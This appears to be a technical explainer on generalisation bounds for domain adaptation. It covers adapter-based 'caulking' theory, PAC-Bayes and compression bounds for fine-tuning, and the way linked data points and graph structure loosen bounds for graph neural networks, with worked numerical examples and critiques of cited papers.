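Caulking theory, named after the sealant builders use to fill gaps, is for users who have some labelled target data. Fukuchi and colleagues split a pre-trained network into a feature extractor $g_e$ and a head $g_h$, and insert a small trainable adapter network, $g_a$, between them. The retailer could use BERT as the feature extractor, add a head trained on book reviews, and then train only the adapter on labelled kitchenware reviews.

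Let $f^*(x)$ be the correct prediction for a target input $x$, such as the probability that a review is positive, and let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of possible adapters. The function $f^*$ is $(\epsilon, \mathcal{G})$-caulkable if

$$\inf_{g_a \in \mathcal{G}} \bigl\| f^* - g_h \circ g_a \circ g_e \bigr\|_{L^2(Q_X)} \le \epsilon,$$

where the norm is the root mean square difference over target inputs. In other words, some adapter in $\mathcal{G}$ makes the combined network almost correct on the target. This condition replaces the assumption that λ is small. A small λ means that one head works for both domains, while caulkability means that the head works on the target after a correction. If the target reverses every label, λ can be 1, but an adapter that reverses the relevant feature may be all that is needed.

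Earlier theories usually bound the target error by a sum of the form

$$m^{-a} + n^{-b},$$

where $m$ is the number of pre-training examples, $n$ is the number of labelled target examples, and $a$ and $b$ are fixed. More pre-training data reduces only the first term. Suppose $b$ is 1/2 and the desired error is 0.1. If the first term is 0.05, the bound requires 400 target examples, and if it is 0.01, about 124. But even with unlimited pre-training data it requires 100. Experiments on scaling suggest that larger pre-trained models make each target example more useful, and a fixed $b$ cannot express this.

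Jiao and colleagues prove a bound of this additive type for contrastive pre-training combined with a domain classifier, with $n$ replaced by the number of labelled source examples. Their pre-training term shrinks very slowly as unlabelled examples are added. For inputs of 100 numbers, ten features and a smoothness of 1, it would take about $10^{38}$ unlabelled examples to make this term as small as the term for 100 labelled examples.

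In the theorem by Fukuchi and colleagues, the exponent depends on how simple the adapter can be. Let $s$ measure this simplicity: roughly $J$ adjustable numbers are enough to approximate any adapter in $\mathcal{G}$ to within $J^{-s}$. Let $h$, which is at most 1, describe the smoothness of the head, with $h = 1$ for a head that has a finite Lipschitz constant. If $f^*$ is caulkable with a small enough $\epsilon$, the expected squared error is at most

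$$C\,n^{-\frac{2hs}{2hs+1}}$$

times a power of $\log n$. If a network pre-trained on more data can use a simpler adapter, $s$ rises and the error falls faster as $n$ grows. For classification, the bound on the excess error over the best possible classifier has half this exponent. The table takes $h = 1$ and ignores logarithms.

| Simplicity $s$ | Exponent for squared error | Target data needed to halve squared error | Target data needed to halve excess classification error |
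|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 2.8 times as much | 8 times as much |
| 2 | 4/5 | 2.4 times as much | 5.7 times as much |
| 4 | 8/9 | 2.2 times as much | 4.8 times as much |

The gain over training from scratch can be much larger. Suppose the correct prediction is a chain of steps, all with a smoothness of 1, where one step depends on ten variables and the others depend on one each. Training from scratch gives a squared error of order $n^{-1/6}$, because the ten-variable step determines the rate. If the pre-trained network already performs that step, the rate becomes $n^{-2/3}$, and halving the error takes about 2.8 times as much target data instead of 64 times.

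The constant $C$ is unknown, so the theorem cannot be used to calculate the error. $C$ also depends on how steep the pre-trained head is, which could change as the model grows. The central claim, that more pre-training data allows a simpler adapter, is an assumption, and Fukuchi and colleagues leave open how to train a network that satisfies it.

### Experiments with adapters

Fukuchi and colleagues tested whether larger models need simpler adapters. They further trained two image networks pre-trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 (26 million weights) and Wide ResNet-50-2 (68 million), on all the domains of the Office-Home collection except clip art. They then inserted adapters of various depths and fine-tuned on clip art. The larger network did best with a single-layer adapter, while the smaller one needed a deeper adapter.

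The other experiment added vision to a language model with 135 million weights. Adapters connected it to an image encoder with either 86 million or 303 million weights. On MMStar, a test of questions about images, the larger encoder again worked best with a shallower adapter.

These results are consistent with the assumption, but they do not test the rate. Both experiments varied the size of the model, but $m$ in the theorem is the number of pre-training examples. Neither varied $n$, so neither measured how quickly the error falls as $n$ grows. In the second experiment, the team also trained the language model along with the adapter, although the theorem treats everything except the adapter as fixed. Each experiment compared only two models and reported the best results, which makes small differences between depths less reliable.

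### Is existing domain adaptation theory insufficient?

Fukuchi and colleagues argue that new tools are needed because some similarity measures can become infinite and some bounds assume a known density ratio. This is a fair criticism of importance weighting and related methods, but it does not apply to the HΔH-divergence, which can never exceed 2. The Ben-David bound instead becomes vacuous when a classifier can separate the domains.

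The Ben-David bound has no term for the amount of pre-training data, which is a stronger argument for their conclusion, but this does not show that all domain adaptation theory is insufficient. HaoChen and colleagues had already analysed pre-trained features without requiring the domains to overlap, and their method needs no target labels. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) develops a domain adaptation theory of fine-tuning with a few target labels. Caulking adds an exponent that can improve with pre-training, but it relies on labelled target examples, so the problem it solves is easier than the retailer's.

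### Pre-trained weights as a reference point

PAC-Bayes bounds grow with the distance between the weights after training and a reference point fixed beforehand. For fine-tuning, the pre-trained weights are a natural reference point, as long as pre-training did not use the labelled examples that enter the bound. If the pre-trained weights are already close to a good solution, fine-tuning needs to change them only slightly, so the distance adds little to the bound.

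In McAllester's bound with $c = 0.75$, 1,600 labelled reviews and $\delta = 0.05$, the KL divergence must be at most 57 to keep the last term at or below 0.1. Fine-tuning all of BERT's 110 million weights could then move a typical weight by only about a thousandth of the standard deviation of the random noise added to it. More noise would allow larger movements, but would probably make the network less accurate.

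Compression bounds measure the change in bits instead. If a code fixed in advance can describe the fine-tuned network, given the pre-trained one, in $B$ bits, there are at most $2^B$ possible networks. The bound for a finite class then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\varepsilon(h) \le \hat\varepsilon(h) + \sqrt{\frac{B\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Changing fewer weights makes the description shorter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this by freezing the pre-trained weights and inserting small trainable matrices (*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, 2023). The table gives the bound for BERT, with one bit per trainable number and $\delta = 0.05$. The LoRA row assumes a rank of one, the smallest possible, in two matrices per layer.

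| What fine-tuning changes | Trainable numbers | Term added with 1,600 reviews | Reviews needed for a term of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head only | 769 | 0.41 | 27,000 |
| Linear head and LoRA | 37,633 | 2.86 | 1.3 million |
| All weights | 110 million | 154 | 3.8 billion |

The bound for the linear head can be non-vacuous, whereas the VC term for the same head was 1.08. But restricting each weight to two values may raise the training error, which is also part of the bound.

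*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained the first such bounds for networks of practical size by compressing them after training. It describes its bounds as far from tight and estimates that a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy would get a sharp bound if it could be compressed to 30 kibibytes, about a tenth of the size achieved. This estimate is consistent with the formula above, which limits the error to about 0.37 with 1.2 million images, compared with a test error of 0.30. A later compression method lowered the bound for another ImageNet network to 40.9%, according to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025).

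### Bounds for language models

The first non-vacuous compression bounds for language models treated each training document as one independent example. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) points out that this leaves a fairly small sample, so the bounds were non-vacuous only for heavily compressed models that wrote poor text. It counts tokens instead of documents and obtains non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights. However, a bound for a compressed model does not automatically cover the original, so *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* develops bounds for trained networks as they are.

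These bounds all apply to error on new data from the training distribution. For a language model, that means error in predicting text like its training text, so a low bound does not limit its error on kitchenware reviews. After fine-tuning on labelled book reviews, the bound covers only new book reviews. Extending it to kitchenware reviews requires an addition from domain adaptation theory, such as importance weights under covariate shift.

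If the retailer fine-tunes on labelled kitchenware reviews instead, the bound applies directly to kitchenware, whatever distribution the pre-training data came from. A small change in the weights and a low training error would then be evidence that pre-training had made the task easier to learn, but would not show how. The bound would be less useful as a guarantee than a simple test on held-out reviews. With 1,600 labelled kitchenware reviews, the bound adds 0.41 to the training error even if only the head is trained, while the test has a margin of 0.034.

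## What goes wrong with the bounds when data points are linked?

Linked data points depend on one another, so a sample of 10,000 may carry little more information than one independent example, and the sampling terms then become vacuous. Links can also make the probability of a label differ between domains, which raises λ. The basic inequality relating target error to source error, divergence and λ still holds.

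### Which steps of the proof survive

Suppose the retailer uses a two-layer graph neural network to sort the products in its graph of joint purchases into categories. Each prediction depends on every product within two steps of the one being classified, so the input is that two-step neighbourhood. A domain is a distribution over such neighbourhoods and a rule for labelling the product at the centre.

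With inputs defined this way, all five lines of the 2010 proof still hold. The triangle inequality compares three labelling rules on the same input, and averaging it over inputs does not require the inputs to be independent. The formula that turns a domain classifier's error into a divergence also holds, because it is only arithmetic on two samples.

When data points are linked, the proof of Theorem 2 fails at the step from samples to distributions. The proof compares the sample with an imaginary second one and swaps examples between them one at a time. A swap leaves the probability of the data unchanged if the examples are independent, but may change it if they are linked, because swapping a product without its neighbours can produce a combination that rarely occurs. Zhang and Amini (2022), in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, point out that the argument works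 only for independent examples. The term $\eta$ in the single-distribution guarantee has the same weakness.

The retailer can avoid the problem by treating one existing graph as the whole domain. If someone picks 1,600 of its products at random and labels them, only the choice of products is random. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the error of a finished classifier on that graph to within 0.034, however densely the products are linked. The divergence between two existing graphs needs no sampling term, because the retailer can see every node in both. But these results do not cover products the retailer adds later, or another retailer's graph.

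### How much a linked sample is worth

A guarantee for new products has to treat the graph as one outcome of a random process. Zhang and Amini describe the dependence with a dependency graph, which joins any two examples that may depend on each other. Sets of examples with no link between them must be independent. The examples can then be sorted into groups so that no two in the same group are joined, and Hoeffding's inequality applies within each group. Janson's inequality combines the groups. For one classifier fixed in advance and $n$ examples,

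$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat\varepsilon(h) - \varepsilon(h)| \ge t\bigr) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2nt^2}{\chi_f}\right).$$

The fractional chromatic number $\chi_f$ is the smallest number of groups needed when an example may belong partly to several groups. The ratio $n/\chi_f$ replaces the sample size. It equals $n$ when the examples are independent and 1 when every example may depend on every other. $\chi_f$ is at most one plus the largest number of neighbours any example has in the dependency graph.

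Take a graph of 10,000 products with at most 10 neighbours each. Assume, generously, that the products' features are independent and that each label depends only on the two-step neighbourhood. Two predictions of a two-layer network can still share inputs if their products lie within four steps of each other, since both may use the features of a product halfway between. The number of other products within four steps can be as high as

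$$10 + 10\cdot 9 + 10\cdot 9^2 + 10\cdot 9^3 = 8{,}200.$$

This allows $\chi_f$ to be as large as 8,201, so the sample may count as only 10,000/8,201, or about 1.2, independent examples in the inequality. At $\delta = 0.05$, the margin of error rises from 0.014 to 1.23, making the bound vacuous even for a single classifier. The table shows how the result improves under other conditions, again with 10,000 nodes.

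| Graph and network | Upper limit on $\chi_f$ | Equivalent independent examples | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10 neighbours, two layers | 8,201 | 1.2 | 1.23 |
| The same, but the graph is a tree | 101 | 99 | 0.14 |
| At most 10 neighbours, one layer | 101 | 99 | 0.14 |
| At most 3 neighbours, two layers | 46 | 217 | 0.09 |
| 200 separate graphs of 50 nodes | 50 | 200 | 0.10 |
| No links | 1 | 10,000 | 0.014 |

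A tree (a connected graph without cycles) needs fewer groups because its nodes can be assigned to groups from one end outwards. Each node then conflicts with at most 100 nodes that already have a group, so 101 groups are enough.

The figure of 1.2 is also a worst case because a dependency graph treats even the slightest dependence as complete. Two products four steps apart may share only one of about a hundred inputs. If the errors on such pairs had an average correlation of 0.01, the training error would vary about as much as one computed from 120 independent products. The retailer could use the figure of 120 only by assuming a limit on the correlation. Real products also tend to resemble their neighbours, so the dependence may extend beyond four steps, in which case even 1.2 could be too high.

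### How links create conditional shift

Two products with the same description can belong to different categories. Suppose a product listed as "stainless steel, 20 cm" is kitchenware with probability 90% if customers mostly buy it with pans, and 20% if they mostly buy it with drills. If 80% of the products with this description are bought with pans in the source, and 30% in the target, then the probability that such a product is kitchenware is 76% in the source and 41% in the target. This is conditional shift for a classifier that uses only descriptions, although the rule based on the description and the neighbours is the same in the source and the target.

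Including the neighbourhood in the input removes this shift only if links mean the same thing in both graphs. Graph domain adaptation methods typically make this assumption, according to *A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

Zhu, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining and Adapting Graph Conditional Shift*, analyse what happens when the assumption fails, using a random graph with two equally common classes. Two nodes are linked with one probability if they share a class and with another if they do not. Each node's features are the centre of its class plus normally distributed noise. The model is a one-layer graph convolutional network (GCN), which averages the features of neighbouring nodes.

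In a simplified version, the class centres are +1 and −1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and every node has exactly ten neighbours. If eight of them share the node's class, the averages centre on +0.6 and −0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.32. Averaging reduces the noise more than the signal, so the GCN is more accurate than a classifier that uses the node's own features. The table shows what happens when both classifiers are trained on such a source and used on graphs with different links.

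| Neighbours in the same class | Error from own features | Error of the GCN |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 (source) | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.16 | 0.97 |

The features of individual nodes have the same distribution in all four graphs, and so do the labels given those features. Only the links differ, but they change how an average relates to the label. Given an average of +0.3, the probability of the positive class is 97% in the source and 77% in the second graph.

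Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks on random graphs. On the source, the GCNs had an error near 0, compared with about 0.2 for an ordinary network. As links between different classes became more common in the target, the GCNs lost their advantage.

Their theorem explains this less well than the example does. They define conditional shift as the share of target inputs whose most probable label differs between the domains. According to one corollary, a GCN always increases conditional shift when only the mix of links changes. According to another, conditional shift is larger than the gap between source and target error. But with six neighbours out of ten in the same class, a positive average still favours the positive class, so the most probable label never changes. Their formula therefore gives a conditional shift of 0, although the error rises by 0.23. Conditional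 shift in the usual sense does occur, because the probabilities change.

To reduce the shift, Zhu and colleagues train the network to bring its predicted target labels closer to the source labels. A second version also aligns the features. They also derive a bound on the target error that includes a Wasserstein term and a joint error. In three transfers involving citation networks, the second version raised the F1 score by an average of 4.4 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for DANN.

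The method cannot detect the failure in the table's last row, where 97% of the predictions are wrong even though the averages and the predicted labels have the same distributions as in the source. A domain classifier that received each node's own features along with its neighbours' average could detect the change, because nodes in that graph tend to differ from their neighbours, but it would not show which labels were correct.

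### A bound with a term for local dependency

A bound first posted in December 2025 tries to account for dependent nodes directly. Tai, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Enhancing Node-Level Graph Domain Adaptation by Alleviating Local Dependency*, assume that the source nodes form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each example depends on the earlier ones only through the one before it. The mixing time, $t_{\text{mix}}$, is roughly the number of steps after which the starting point no longer matters. They also assume that one rule labels nodes from their own features in both domains, and that the classifiers have a Lipschitz constant of at most $K$ and a VC dimension of $d$. After two corrections, their bound for $N$ source nodes is

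$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \hat\varepsilon_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{8d\log(eN/d)}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{18\,t_{\text{mix}}\log(2/\delta)}{N}} + 2K\,W_1(D_S, D_T) + \lambda.$$

The theorem in the main text divides the last two terms by $N$, but the version proved in the appendix does not. Dividing them by $N$ would mean that any difference between the domains had a negligible effect on the bound if the source graph were large enough.

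The other correction is to the mixing term, which should have $N$ where Tai and colleagues have $N^2$. The term comes from an inequality in Paulin (2012), *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods*, which adds up the squared effects of all $N$ examples. Tai and colleagues use only the largest squared effect. With 10,000 nodes, a mixing time of 100 and $\delta = 0.05$, the correction raises the term from 0.008 to 0.81. The term with the VC dimension probably needs correcting too, because its proof relies on swapping independent examples.

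In another version of the bound, Tai and colleagues replace the mixing time with forest complexity, a measure of how far the dependency graph is from having no cycles. *McDiarmid-Type Inequalities for Graph-Dependent Variables and Stability Bounds* (2019) leaves open how to estimate this measure efficiently. For a square grid, Tai and colleagues calculate that the sampling error shrinks only as $N^{-1/4}$. This slow rate comes from their method. The nodes of a grid can be sorted into two groups, like the squares of a chessboard, and Zhang and Amini use such groups to derive bounds that keep the usual rate of $N^{-1/2}$.

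Tai and colleagues also argue that conditional shift given the neighbours is possible only if the nodes' features depend on one another. This holds if a node's label is also independent of its neighbours' features given its own, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose nodes come in linked pairs and each node's feature is an independent, fair coin flip. In the source, a node has label 1 if the two features in its pair differ, and in the target, if they match. Given only its own feature, a node has label 1 with probability 1/2 in both domains, so there is no conditional shift in own features. Given both features, however, every label is reversed in the target. A classifier that uses both can be perfect on the source and wrong on every target node, and λ is 1.

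The practical proposal is to make the features of different nodes less correlated. Tai and colleagues prove that a simplified GCN increases their measure of correlation with every layer. But the measure also grows when the features merely get larger. For two linked nodes, the first layer gives both the same features, so they cannot become any more alike. Each later layer still doubles those features, which multiplies the measure by 16.

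Their network uses graph transformer layers, which weight a node's neighbours by relevance, and adds a penalty on correlation. It had the best F1 score on eight of ten transfers between citation networks, blog networks and two halves of a medical citation network. On the six transfers between citation networks, it averaged 74.5%, compared with 59.0% for the method it modifies.

The penalty on correlation explains only a small part of this gain. Removing it lowered the average by 2.3 points, while removing a different term that makes linked nodes' features more similar lowered it by 9.2 points. According to the theory, this similarity is the kind of dependence that causes poor transfer, so the experiments give little support to that explanation.

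### Many independent graphs

The usual sampling argument holds again when the task is to classify whole graphs, because every link lies inside a single example. For a toxicity classifier tested on 1,600 independently sampled molecules, Hoeffding's inequality again gives a margin of 0.034. Theorem 2 also applies if the hypothesis class consists of networks that take whole molecules as inputs, though this class may be rich enough to make the bound vacuous.

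Independent sampling is still an assumption. If a laboratory makes 40 variants of each of 40 basic structures, the 1,600 molecules may provide only as much information as 40 independent examples. Conditional shift can also occur, for instance if two laboratories define toxicity differently. But it cannot come from links outside the input, because there are none.

Zhu and colleagues tested both node and graph classification. On three sets of molecules, where source and target had different basic structures, DANN raised the area under the ROC curve (AUC) by an average of 4.8 percentage points. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Their own method gained about 5 points, so the clear advantage it had over DANN on nodes almost disappeared. They suggest that graph classification is closer to the image tasks for which DANN was designed.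 The node and graph results are only loosely comparable, because the node results use F1 instead of AUC.

### Relational databases

Relational deep learning trains graph neural networks on the graph formed by a database's rows and the references between them. Suppose the retailer wants to predict which of 10,000 customers will order again. A two-layer network can reach a customer's orders in one step and the products in those orders in two.

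Popular records then create a lot of dependence. If 5,000 customers have bought the same kettle, all 5,000 predictions can use the kettle's row. No two of these customers can be in the same independent group, so $\chi_f$ is at least 5,000 and the sample counts as at most two examples. The retailer could remove this source of dependence by treating the product table as fixed, but the guarantee would then apply only to the current catalogue.

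Training on past orders to predict future ones adds a change of domain. The same customer may also appear in the training data at several dates. Even a perfect correction for dependence would only show that the training error is close to the expected error on past orders.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Relatron* that this makes it hard to choose a model. They trained many versions of each network, then compared the one that scored best on a validation period with the one that scored best on the later test period. In predicting which users would ignore event invitations, GraphSAGE, a standard graph network, had a test AUC of 72.3% when chosen by validation score and 86.4% when chosen by test score. For a task about racing drivers, the gap was only 1.3 points. Chen and colleagues attribute such gaps to changes between the two periods. Part of each gap must also be luck, because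 the best of many test scores is usually too optimistic.

There appears to be no published bound on target error for relational deep learning or for relational foundation models, at least among preprints since June 2025. A relational foundation model is a pre-trained network that makes predictions on new databases without further training.

*Why Tabular Foundation Models Excel on Relational Data They Have Never Seen* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent theory, but for a simpler alternative. This method summarises each row's linked records with fixed operations such as averages and counts, then gives the resulting table to a model pre-trained on single tables. The model predicts a new row's label from labelled example rows. On six groups of benchmarks, this approach outperformed foundation models built for relational data.

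Xu and colleagues explain this by considering what happens as the number of labelled rows grows without limit. If the rows behave as if they were independent, and the summaries keep the information that matters for the label, the ideal prediction approaches the best approximation that the pre-training assumptions allow. They give no rate of convergence, so the retailer cannot calculate an error for 1,600 rows or any other number. They also assume that the probability of a label given the neighbourhood stays the same as the database grows, which rules out conditional shift.

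Xu and colleagues recommend choosing the example rows uniformly at random from the past, because rows chosen this way may be roughly independent in a large database. Some relational models instead choose the rows that random walks from the test row reach most often. Xu and colleagues compare these rows to a single draw from a complicated joint distribution, which is close to the worst case in the product graph.

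*Relational In-Context Learning via Synthetic Pre-training with Structural Prior* (2026) assumes that rows depend on one another only through their links when it generates artificial databases for pre-training. This assumption is too weak for Janson's inequality, which requires rows without a direct link to be fully independent. If each customer in a chain of referrals imitates the previous one, the first and third customers have no direct link, but their behaviour is still related. A bound for such data would also need a limit on how slowly the dependence fades along the chain, as the mixing time provides for a Markov chain.

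## What bounds exist for graph neural networks, and how loose are they?

Most bounds for graph neural networks add three terms: the source error, a Lipschitz constant times a distance between the two domains' graphs, and a joint error that depends on target labels. These bounds can be extremely loose, because the second term can exceed 1 when graphs differ by a single link, and the worst-case Lipschitz constant can grow elevenfold with each layer. No published work appears to compare a complete bound with measured target error on a graph benchmark. Researchers have calculated single terms or used a bound to motivate a training method.

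### The common form

Take a network that classifies whole graphs. An encoder $f$ turns a graph into a feature vector, and a classifier $g$ turns that vector into a number between 0 and 1. Let $\eta$ be a distance between graphs, and suppose that $f$ and $g$ have Lipschitz constants of at most $C_f$ and $C_g$. For any two graphs,

$$|g(f(G_1)) - g(f(G_2))| \le C_g\,\|f(G_1) - f(G_2)\| \le C_f C_g\,\eta(G_1, G_2).$$

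The whole network $h = g \circ f$ therefore has a constant of at most $C_f C_g$. You, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Domain Adaptation via Theory-Grounded Spectral Regularization*, put this constant into the general Wasserstein bound. Without its sampling term, the result is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + 2\,C_f C_g\,W_1(D_S, D_T) + \omega,$$

where $\omega$ is the smallest joint error of any network with the same limits on its two constants. They assume covariate shift, but $\omega$ can be above 0 even then, because the true labelling rule may be too steep for such a network.

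A second version of the bound, for learners with a few labelled target graphs, allows the labelling rules to differ. It replaces $\omega$ with the change in the network's error when one domain's rule replaces the other's. This change also depends on target labels. With 1,900 source graphs and 100 labelled target graphs, the second version reduces the Wasserstein term by only 5%.

You and colleagues measure the distance between two graphs by matching their nodes as closely as possible, then adding the difference between their feature matrices to the difference between their adjacency matrices, which record the links between nodes. Each difference is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries. One missing link changes two entries of the adjacency matrix from 1 to 0, so it contributes $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41. If no source graph has exactly the same links as any target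 graph, $W_1$ is at least 1.41. The Wasserstein term is then at least $2.83\,C_f C_g$, so it falls below 1 only if $C_f C_g$ is below about 0.35.

### Bounding the constant through the spectrum

You et al. calculate $C_f$ from the eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix $A$. An eigenvector of $A$ is a pattern of values on the nodes that $A$ only rescales, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the scaling factor. Their encoder first applies a graph filter, $S(A) = \sum_k s_k A^k$, to the node features, which rescales each of these patterns by $S(\lambda_i)$. It then applies a weight matrix and a simple non-linear function, and combines the nodes' features into one vector.

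Two properties of $S$ determine the constant. The maximum frequency response is the largest value of $|S(\lambda_i)|$, and it limits the effect of changes to node features. Spectral smoothness is the smallest $C_\lambda$ for which $|S(\lambda_i) - S(\lambda_j)| \le C_\lambda|\lambda_i - \lambda_j|$, and it limits the effect of changes to links. If the feature and weight matrices have norms of at most 1, the result is

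$$C_f = \max\bigl\{C_\lambda K_1 + \epsilon K_2,\; \max_i |S(\lambda_i)|\bigr\},$$

where $\epsilon$ limits how much the links can differ and $K_2$ comes from a remainder term. $K_1$ is the largest value of $1 + \tau\sqrt{N}$ for graphs with $N$ nodes, and $\tau$ measures how differently the two graphs' eigenvectors point. For 100 nodes, the formula for $\tau$ allows a $K_1$ of almost 2,300, even with the signs of the eigenvectors chosen to make it small. The constant can thus be large for a very smooth filter.

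The lemma's constant is also too small for encoders that sum the node features, where it needs an extra factor of $\sqrt N$. You et al. apply the lemma to these encoders as well as to those that average or take the maximum, and they used sums in their experiments. Suppose one graph has 100 unlinked nodes, each with a single feature of 0.1, and a second graph is the same except that every feature is 0. For a filter that leaves features unchanged, the lemma limits the difference between the outputs to 1, but the sums differ by 10.

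### Depth, degree and normalisation

Suppose each layer adds a node's features to those of its neighbours, and no node has more than 10 neighbours. Adding the node itself amounts to giving it a self-loop, so each sum has at most 11 entries, and the matrix $A + I$ has a norm of at most 11. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Probabilistic Lipschitz Constraints* (2021) shows that a filter's Lipschitz constant for changes in features equals its maximum frequency response. Since the constants of successive layers multiply, the worst-case factor for three layers with weight matrices of norm 1 is

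$$11 \times 11 \times 11 = 1{,}331.$$

A graph in which every node has 10 neighbours can reach this factor. If the layers are linear, raising every feature by 0.001 raises every node's output by 1.331. The worst case requires the changes to reinforce one another. If the changes were independent, with random signs, one layer would typically multiply them by about 3.3 instead of 11.

Many networks use a normalised adjacency matrix, which divides the entry for nodes $u$ and $v$ by $\sqrt{(n_u+1)(n_v+1)}$, where $n_u$ and $n_v$ are the numbers of neighbours of $u$ and $v$. This matrix has a norm of 1, so the factor for three layers is also 1. The table compares the two designs for three layers without non-linear functions, so the layers together form a single filter.

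| Aggregation | Filter | Maximum response | $C_\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with self-loops, at most 10 neighbours | $(1+\lambda_i)^3$ | 1,331 | At most 363 |
| Normalised | $\lambda_i^3$ | 1 | At most 3 |

In the second row, $\lambda_i$ is an eigenvalue of the normalised matrix. The constant may be far above 1 even in that row, because $K_1$ still multiplies $C_\lambda$ when links change.

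If every node has exactly 10 neighbours, normalising only divides every sum by 11, and rescaling features does not tighten the bound. For other graphs, normalisation changes what the network can compute. For example, if all features are 1, three layers of sums give 27 on each node of a ring, where every node has two neighbours, and 1,331 on each node of a graph where every node has ten. Three normalised layers give 1 on every node of both graphs, so averaging over the nodes gives the same result for both.

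Normalising the features makes the constant smaller, but it can also raise the joint error by removing the information that determines the label. If the two kinds of graph have opposite labels and each makes up half of both domains, any classifier on the normalised features has an error of at least 0.5 in each domain. The joint error is then at least 1, which makes the bound vacuous.

### From the bound to training methods

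You et al. recognise this trade-off and propose two training penalties, one on spectral smoothness and one on the maximum response. They recommend the smoothness penalty, which makes the network less sensitive to links, when labels depend mainly on node features, and the response penalty when labels depend mainly on links.

They tested this by training on human protein interactions and predicting those of mice, zebrafish, fruit flies and yeast. For interactions that they expected to depend on links, the response penalty raised the average AUC from 71.7% to 72.7%, while the smoothness penalty lowered it to 71.1%. For interactions that they expected to depend on protein sequences, the smoothness penalty raised the average AUC from 78.8% to 79.4%, and the response penalty made almost no difference. In both cases the better penalty was the one they predicted, but the gains are small and come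 from three runs per species. The main text gives no value for the constant or the whole bound, so the experiments support the choice of penalty but don't show how tight the bound is.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Propagation for Unsupervised Graph Domain Adaptation*, extend the bound to several layers and use it to justify a method, A2GNN, that has two branches with shared weights. The source branch classifies nodes from their own features, while the target branch first combines each node's features with its neighbours' $k$ times. Liu and colleagues argue that this design has a smaller Lipschitz constant and hence a tighter bound.

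The argument has two problems. First, it relies on a lemma that repeated propagation strictly reduces the filter's response. But the largest eigenvalue of the normalised matrix is always 1, and $1^k = 1$, so the maximum response stays the same.

The second problem is that the bound compares one function's errors on two domains, but A2GNN uses a different function on each. In the earlier random graph where only two of a node's ten neighbours share its class, a classifier trained on the nodes' own features has an error of 0.16, but 0.97 if it receives the average of the neighbours' features instead. This happens even if source and target are the same graph, where the distance between the domains is 0, so the Wasserstein term cannot account for the rise in error.

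The design still worked well on citation networks, where linked papers tend to share a topic. The table gives macro F1 for transfer from DBLP to ACM papers.

| Where the network combines neighbours' features | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Neither graph | 57.4% |
| Source only | 55.7% |
| Target only | 75.4% |
| Both graphs | 72.4% |

On another transfer, F1 was highest with 5 to 15 rounds of propagation and declined with more. Liu and colleagues acknowledge having no theoretical evidence that adding layers keeps tightening the bound.

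They also tested the penalties by You and colleagues on two social networks of Twitch users. With the penalties, macro F1 was 50.3% from Germany to England and 46.1% from England to Germany. An ordinary graph convolutional network without adaptation scored 54.6% and 51.0%, so a training method designed to tighten the bound can perform worse than no adaptation.

### Tree mover's distance

*Tree Mover's Distance* (Chuang and Jegelka, 2022) defines a distance between graphs that more closely follows how a graph neural network processes them. The distance compares the graphs' computation trees. A node's tree has the node at its root, its neighbours as children, their neighbours as grandchildren, and so on. A network with $L$ layers needs trees with $L+1$ levels.

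The distance between two trees is the difference between their roots' features, plus a weight times the smallest total distance between the subtrees below the roots, over all ways of pairing them. If one root has fewer subtrees, blank ones are added to match the number, each a single node with a feature of 0. The tree mover's distance between two graphs is the smallest total distance over all ways of pairing all their trees, again with blanks if one graph has fewer nodes.

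Removing one link from a triangle whose nodes all have a feature of 1 leaves a path of three nodes. For a one-layer network, every node's tree in the triangle has two children. In the path, the middle node's tree still has two, but each end node's tree has only one. Each missing child adds 1 to the distance between the two graphs, so the distance is 2.

For a two-layer network, the weight is 2 between the root and its children and ½ between children and grandchildren.

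| Node of the path | What its tree lacks, compared with the triangle | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First end | One child with two children of its own | 2 × (1 + ½ + ½) = 4 |
| Middle | One grandchild below each of its two children | 2 × (½ + ½) = 2 |
| Second end | One child with two children of its own | 2 × (1 + ½ + ½) = 4 |

The distance is 10. Adding each node to its neighbours twice multiplies the features by $(I+A)^2 = I + 2A + A^2$. The weights are the coefficients 1, 2, 1, a row of Pascal's triangle, so a child counts twice and a grandchild once.

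Chuang and Jegelka prove that a network's outputs for two graphs differ by at most this distance multiplied by $K$, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. The bound can be exact in the example. A network that twice replaces each node's value with the sum of its own and its neighbours' values, then adds up the values of all the nodes, gives 27 for the triangle and 17 for the path. The difference is 10, which equals the bound because $K$ is 1 and the distance is 10.

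The error bound is loose. Suppose the source contains only triangles, all with label 1, and the target contains only paths. Dividing the network's output by 27 gives a source error of 0 and $K = 1/27$. The distance between the domains is 10.

| True label of the paths | Target error | Wasserstein term | Joint error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1.37 |

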